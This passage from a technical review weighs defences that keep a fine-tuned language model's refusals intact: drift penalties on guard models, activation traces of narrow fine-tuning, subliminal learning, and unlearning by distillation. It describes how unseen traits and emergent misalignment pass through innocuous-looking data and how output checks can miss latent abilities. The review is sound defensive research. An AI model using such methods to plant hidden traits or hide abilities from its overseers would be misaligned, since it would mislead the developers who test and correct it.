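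The differences may also be no larger than the variation between runs. Undefended Llama-3 scored 66.0 in the main experiments and 52.2 in the ablation, on the same tasks. That difference is more than twice the gap between the weight restriction alone and both constraints together. It is also odd that, on every model, training with both constraints gave higher task accuracy than training with either one or neither. A second constraint might occasionally reduce overfitting, but there is no obvious reason for it to help so consistently.

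### Guard models with changed geometry

Some companies use guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before another model answers them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and found that all three changed substantially. Their defense penalizes drift on 80 prompts, half of them harmful, in a subspace of 32 directions at each of several layers:

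$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_l \lVert w_l \odot U_l\, \delta h_l(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The rows of $U_l$ are the directions, chosen mainly to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and $w_l$ contains a weight for each. The penalty's overall strength also rises when the penalty's gradient conflicts with the task loss gradient.

Hossain and colleagues call $w_l$ an estimate of Fisher information, but they compute it as the average of $(U_l h_l)^2$, rescaled so that the weights average 1, without using gradients of the model's outputs. The penalty is therefore strongest in the directions where activations are largest, which may not be the ones that affect the outputs most. Elastic Feature Consolidation does use output gradients.

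Attack success against the guard model WildGuard was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Yet the penalty hardly reduced drift within the protected subspace, which at the last layer was 17.21 without it and 17.17 with it. The gap between hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the spread within each group, did increase, from 0.97 in the original model to 1.08 with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues conclude that their method sharpened the boundary instead of merely preserving it.

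This is a useful example of a drift penalty changing the geometry, but the claim of a sharper boundary is uncertain. The distance between the two groups grew from 37.1 to 62.7 according to the text, but fell from 11.03 to 8.64 according to the main table. The loss is smallest when nothing has moved, so it does not reward separating the groups more than the original model did. The extra safety must therefore have come from how the penalty interacted with the new training or from chance, rather than from simply preserving the reference's behavior.

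The most dramatic result warrants even more caution. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on 20 prompts fell from 85% to zero after fine-tuning and recovered to 75% with the penalty. After fewer than 200 updates, the unprotected model's CKA, cosine similarity and distance between groups were all exactly zero. The software would give those values if it had recorded zeros in place of the hidden states, so a numerical failure could explain the collapse.

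### Does safety have directions of its own?

If safety and ordinary abilities share directions, a penalty on the safety directions will also interfere with useful learning. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen models suggests this is a real risk. The results here partly support this. A strong ProCon penalty throughout training reduced task accuracy, and RefusalGuard had the lowest accuracy of the four methods in its comparison. But CWAC and the light version of ProCon barely reduced accuracy. Shared directions make it harder to protect safety without losing accuracy, but not impossible.

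Of the three teams, only Peng and colleagues cite this finding, which they use to argue that constraining weights alone is insufficient. The finding applies equally to their own method, which depends on identifying a safety subspace and safety features. Their partial answer is that a sparse autoencoder can separate features that overlap in the raw activations, but they do not report whether the 100 selected features are also active in ordinary tasks. The SDP researchers similarly answer that two behaviors can use the same neurons and still have different directions. The small cosine in their models supports this for reasoning and refusal, but not for every useful ability.

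### Dispositions that nobody has located

The more serious limitation is that all these methods protect only dispositions that someone has already located. The trainer has to supply harmful and harmless prompts, or refusals and compliant replies, and the resulting directions reflect those examples. An aligned model has other dispositions worth keeping, such as admitting uncertainty or disagreeing with a user who is wrong, and a refusal direction may be unrelated to them. A developer would have to realize that each of these was at risk and then supply examples of it.

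Gaps can appear even in refusal behavior. With Hossain and colleagues' penalty, WildGuard's attack success rate on requests about physical harm rose to 10%, although it had been zero both originally and after ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the rise to thin coverage of that subject in their 80 prompts. This explanation is plausible, though the category may have contained only ten requests, in which case the rise came from a single reply.

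A small change to the toy network shows what directional matching can miss. Suppose explosives and stalking no longer share a harm signal, so that $h_2 = x_2$, $h_3 = x_3$, and either can trigger a refusal. A refusal direction computed from requests about explosives is then $(0, 1, 0)$. Suppose also the anchor prompts include $(1, 0, 0.5)$, the harmless question that touches on stalking. If training cuts the weight on $x_3$ to zero, $h_3$ falls from 0.5 to 0 on this prompt and the model stops refusing stalking requests. Full hidden-state matching gives a penalty of 0.25, while the directional penalty is zero.

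Adding an equal number of stalking requests to the harmful examples would turn the direction halfway toward $h_3$ and raise the directional penalty to 0.125. But the developer would have to know that stalking needed its own examples. Full matching penalized the change without them, which is a reason to accept some of its extra interference with new learning.

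## What activations and outputs on ordinary text reveal about a disposition

Penalties on selected directions protect only dispositions that someone has already located. Matching whole hidden states could protect others too, but only if a disposition leaves a trace in the activations on prompts that do not elicit it. The harm signal in the toy network left such a trace because we built the example that way. Hidden-state matching also interferes with new learning, so it is worth using only if the activations carry more of the trace than the outputs on the same prompts do. Experiments support the claim that activations contain such traces for some kinds of training, but the evidence that they carry more of the trace than outputs is much weaker.

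### Reading a model's training from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of narrow fine-tuning in models' activations on unrelated text. It studied 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given an unusual property. These were based on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as how to bake a cake. Six had emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

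The researchers ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and compared the residual stream in the middle layer at the first five tokens. At position $t$, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{l,t}(x;\theta) - h_{l,t}(x;\theta_0)\right].$$

The vector $\bar\delta_t$ is the drift that hidden-state matching penalizes, averaged over texts. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so a penalty at the same layer and position would be at least $\lVert \bar\delta_t \rVert_2^2$.

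The researchers read the difference by inserting a scaled copy of it into the model's activations on a prompt that repeats tokens, then recording which tokens the model predicted. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the subject of the training. These tokens included "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model. The researchers also added the difference to the trained model's activations while it answered 20 everyday requests. With the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice began talking about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

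An agent built on GPT-5 then had to work out each model's training objective. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, giving a 2 for roughly the right subject and higher grades for specific details.

| What the agent received | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
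| Ordinary replies and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is unfair to output matching, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that activations contain more than outputs. The third agent read sampled replies, while a KL penalty compares whole next-token distributions, which show much smaller changes. The researchers also gave the first two agents replies produced by amplifying the difference in activations, but gave the third agent no equivalent for outputs. Minder and colleagues mention work by Aranguri and McGrath that brought out rare unwanted behaviors by amplifying the differences between two models' logits.

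The traces also show what a model has newly learned rather than the losses that worry a developer. A model trained on cake recipes would probably carry a trace of baking whether or not it still refused to help a stalker. More realistic training on a single field left a weaker trace, and the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or none. A customer's dataset is often narrow, so training on it will likely cause some drift on ordinary text, but that drift need not include the change that weakens refusals.

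### Removing the trace

Penalizing a readable trace might not prevent the change. Minder and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the trained model's activations along $\bar\delta_t$ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, so the trace had helped the models predict that data. Predictions on unrelated text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, while the Gemma result was unclear. They interpret the trace as overfitting, because every training document shares a subject and the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time.

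A penalty on the trace would therefore conflict with the task loss. A model still in training can also learn the same thing another way, unlike a finished model whose activations are edited. Minder and colleagues tried removing concepts from the activations during fine-tuning, but this did little to reduce the traces.

Mixing the 40,000 documents about false facts with up to 80,000 passages of web text worked much better. Even 4,000 passages reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agents no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. The mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

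The Qwen and Gemma results weaken the case for hidden-state matching. Training on web text resembles output matching on ordinary prompts because it pulls the model's predictions on such text toward those of a general language model. This training removed most of the readable trace, but the false beliefs largely survived. A model can apparently hold a disposition that shows only faintly in its average activations on unrelated text. Individual activations might still differ in ways that don't appear in the average, and a squared-distance penalty would detect those differences.

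### Subliminal learning

A model's outputs on unrelated prompts can contain information about a disposition that a human reader would miss. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any completion that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was the same model without the system prompt, yet it often came to prefer owls.

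In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favorite animal 3.1% of the time. A student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers did so 2.9% of the time, and a student of the cat-loving teacher did so 91.1% of the time.

The effect depends heavily on the model, the trait and the training settings. In *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), a teacher with a system prompt passed on a simple preference to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on the more complex claim that AI is superior to humans. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter then named the cat 87% of the time, but one with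 all its weights trainable did so only 3% of the time. The student with all its weights trainable also acquired the preference when given 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a smaller dataset up to 40 times was much less effective.

Sampled numbers therefore carry the trait only faintly, and training may need a great many of them to recover it. A KL penalty should provide more information about the trait per prompt, because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of relying on one sampled token.

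### The theorem and its conditions

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a trait should transfer. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), the proof assumes a single gradient step and that teacher and student start from the same weights. Li and colleagues give a related derivation for a network with separate outputs for the trait and for imitation.

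Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that falls as a model acquires the trait. The teacher starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step $\Delta = -\eta_T \nabla\mathcal{L}$. On some unrelated input, its outputs then differ from the original ones by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs at $\theta_0$. The student also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is

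$$d = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta.$$

Since $\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\Delta/\eta_T$, the student's step changes the trait loss by about

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}^\top d = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert_2^2,$$

which is never positive. Imitating the teacher on any input whatever therefore moves the student toward the trait or, if $J\Delta = 0$, leaves the trait loss unchanged to first order.

Li and colleagues extend the analysis to real training, which takes many steps. The helpful term remains, but there are two new terms, one from changes in the Jacobian and one from the teacher's other training examples. Li and colleagues argue that the new terms behave like noise and average out. This is an assumption, though it fits their measurements on a small digit classifier, where the student's steps were noisy but kept pointing toward the trait on average.

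That classifier had extra outputs that the teacher's training loss did not include. A student trained only to match those outputs on random noise then classified 75.2% of handwritten digits correctly. A student with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about chance.

In the owl experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt, so the theorem does not strictly apply. According to Feng and colleagues, Blank and colleagues argue that such a prompt acts like a fixed direction added to the activations, and that training on the teacher's numbers teaches the student that direction. The activation study is consistent with this, since its agent identified the cat-loving model from activations on web text without asking the model any questions.

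### Pulling a drifted model back toward its start

When a penalty anchors a model to a reference, the reference is the teacher and the model in training is the student, whose weights have drifted from the reference by $d$. A gradient step on half the squared difference in outputs changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top J d$. A small enough step never increases the distance from the reference weights, because $d^\top J^\top J d = \lVert Jd \rVert_2^2$ cannot be negative. The penalty will therefore pull the weights back using anchor prompts on any subject, even lists of numbers, as long as the drift affects the outputs on those prompts. The condition on starting weights also holds, because the trained model began as the reference.

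However, the theorem covers the customer's loss. If one step on that loss produced the drift, then by the same calculation the penalty's step raises the loss by about $(\eta/\eta_T)\lVert Jd \rVert_2^2$, so the guaranteed effect is that the model unlearns some of the customer's task. The developer wants this if the task teaches bad medical advice, but not if it teaches algebra and the refusals weakened only as a side effect.

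The theorem does not guarantee that those refusals will recover. Let $g$ be the gradient of some measure of refusal. The drift changed that measure by about $g^\top d$, and the penalty's step changes it by about $-\eta\, g^\top J^\top J d$. These changes are guaranteed to have opposite signs if $J^\top J$ weights every direction equally, but a finite set of anchor prompts weights them very unequally. The penalty does not correct any part of the drift that has no effect on the anchor outputs.

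The same calculation applies to hidden states, with their Jacobian in place of $J$, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either hidden states or outputs as the target. Fine-tuning also keeps moving the model away from the reference while the penalty pulls it back. The student in subliminal learning has no such competing objective.

### Stopping a hidden trait from transferring

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty can block subliminal learning. If it can, output matching can protect against changes that no reader would see in the training data. Their method, liminal training, penalizes KL divergence from the original model on the biased training data itself. The penalty has full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then fades linearly to zero.

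Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training on number sequences from a teacher model that loved a particular animal raised the students' probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. When the teacher wrote solutions to math problems instead, the increases were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, so the students still learned the math.

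A further experiment used a visible trait. The teacher solved the problems in French, and the experimenters then tested a 1.5-billion-parameter student in English.

| Training | Replies in French (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| No penalty | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| KL in first pass, then fading | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| KL in first pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| KL in last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |
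| Constant KL | 4.3 | 38.2 |

Protection from an early penalty lasted after the penalty ended, as it did with ProCon's refusal direction but not with KL and emergent misalignment. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the early schedules because they average the trait over checkpoints throughout training, including those where the penalty was still active. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transfer misalignment this way but could not induce it reliably, so the results cover only preferences and style.

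The KL penalty probably works here because it acts on the outputs that carry the trait. The hidden signal in a list of numbers is a small departure from what the original model would have written, and a KL penalty toward that model discourages the student from fitting that departure. A penalty on separate anchor prompts would lack this advantage.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* aims an output penalty at one known trait. It measures the log-probabilities $\ell_\theta$ of a fixed set of answers to probe prompts and combines them into a single number,

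$$\delta c = w^\top\left(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0}\right),$$

with $w$ chosen so that $\delta c$ rises as the model moves toward the trait. The penalty is zero while $\delta c$ stays within a set band and grows quadratically outside it. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task, while a KL penalty strong enough to do as well cost about 12 points. It was less cheap on Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal tests, and only one of the five animal preferences had transferred to any great extent. Like a refusal direction, the method protects against nothing that the developer has not named.

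Penalties on the weights can make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the cat preference from 10,000 sequences. When they penalized the size of the adapter's weights, it acquired the preference at least about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter. In a related setting, where the teacher answered ordinary instructions, penalizing a fully trained model's distance from its original weights raised transfer only slightly. These results are closer to worst cases than to typical ones, because they report each configuration at the learning rate with the strongest transfer.

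Their explanation is that the hidden preference is a simple change to the student, and regularization favors simple changes. This explanation resembles Soligo and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment and strengthens the prediction that L2SP would be a poor defense against it.

Feng and colleagues also report stronger transfer with a larger $\beta$ in DPO, a method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They treat $\beta$ as the strength of a KL penalty. The finding seems to contradict the results for liminal training, but it is weak evidence about output matching as a penalty. DPO has no separate KL term on a set of prompts; $\beta$ only scales how the loss compares the two answers' probabilities under the trained model with their probabilities under the reference.

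### Copying outputs into fresh weights

Latent abilities can also fail to transfer through a model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages by minimizing KL divergence, and did the same with a randomly initialized network. The divergence fell close to zero in both cases.

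All three models now behaved alike, but differences appeared when they were trained further on Korean. The formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. An experiment with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, gave the same result. Matching outputs had hidden the bilingual model's Korean ability without removing it, even though the matching prompts included Korean text.

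Next, Lee and colleagues suppressed the ability with ordinary unlearning methods and trained a fresh network to copy the suppressed model. The new network behaved like the suppressed model but mostly lacked the hidden ability, and relearned it much more slowly. One of the unlearning methods, RMU, pushes hidden states toward a random direction on the unwanted material and matches them to the original model's on the rest. The ability came back more easily after RMU alone than after RMU followed by copying into a fresh network, so changing the activations did not by itself remove the latent ability.

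This seems to conflict with subliminal learning, where a student model acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that do not show it. Shared starting weights may explain the difference. When the teacher and student start from the same weights, their weights remain close, and each step of imitation tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, even in ways unrelated to the visible outputs. A freshly initialized network does not start close to the teacher, so it can reproduce the outputs in many ways, and nothing steers it toward the teacher's internal mechanisms.

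The digit classifiers fit this explanation. So do the tests across model families in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, where a teacher from the student's own family passed on its love of owls to the extent that students named the owl 7% to 29% of the time, but a teacher from another family left the rate at about 2% or less. Lee and colleagues also varied the starting weights gradually. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's weights to

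$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, and then trains the student to recover the suppressed model's outputs. The larger $\alpha$ was, the more slowly the student relearned Korean, though repairing it also took more computation.

The two cases also differ in ways other than their starting weights. A preference for owls is a small adjustment to a model that already knows about owls, whereas Korean requires a lot of knowledge that a fresh network lacks. The owl-loving teacher would also name the owl if asked, while the suppressed teacher gave poor answers in Korean, which the student copied directly. Starting the student from the same random weights its teacher had before pretraining would help separate these explanations.

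The Korean result is partly reassuring for a developer who anchors a model. The anchored model starts with the reference's weights and therefore all of its latent dispositions, and training may leave many of them in place even if no anchor prompt elicits them. But the same result means that the developer cannot confirm that these dispositions survived by checking that the two models' outputs agree.

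### Both targets on the same prompts

Li and colleagues argue that a language model's outputs preserve almost all the information in its last hidden state, because the vocabulary is so much larger than the state. They treat the unembedding as lossless and assume it preserves all directions about equally. A large random matrix would do this, but after training some directions influence the logits far more than others. The argument also covers only the last layer, so it does not apply to a signal that an earlier layer computes and later layers discard.

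They also trained students to match a cat-loving teacher's hidden state directly, on $k$ randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,584. The teacher named the cat 90.1% of the time.

| Dimensions matched | Student names the cat |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 3% |
| 1 | about 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 50–63% |
| 500 | about 88% |

The preference is evidently spread so widely through the hidden state that a few dimensions can transmit much of it. This supports the idea that matching hidden states can affect behavior far from the matched prompts. But the student trained only on sampled numbers reached 91.1%, so neither target has an advantage here. Because both brought the student to roughly the teacher's own rate, a difference between them could only appear with a trait that is harder to transfer or with much less data.

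The choice of prompts mattered much more. With sampled outputs, number prompts produced a cat preference of 90.8%, random gibberish 63.1% and medical questions 34.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this to unstructured inputs, which they say activate more of the network, as random noise did in the digit classifier, where it transferred more than real images of digits. This does not explain why numbers had a larger effect than gibberish, which is presumably less structured. Still, the results suggest that anchor prompts need not resemble the behavior they are meant to protect, and that realistic text may not be the best choice.

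Kaczér and colleagues also used the same prompts for both targets when they compared KL with LDIFS, but their LDIFS penalty was probably too weak for a fair test. Both experiments tested whether a model would acquire a trait, whereas anchoring has to preserve a trait the model already has while it learns something else.
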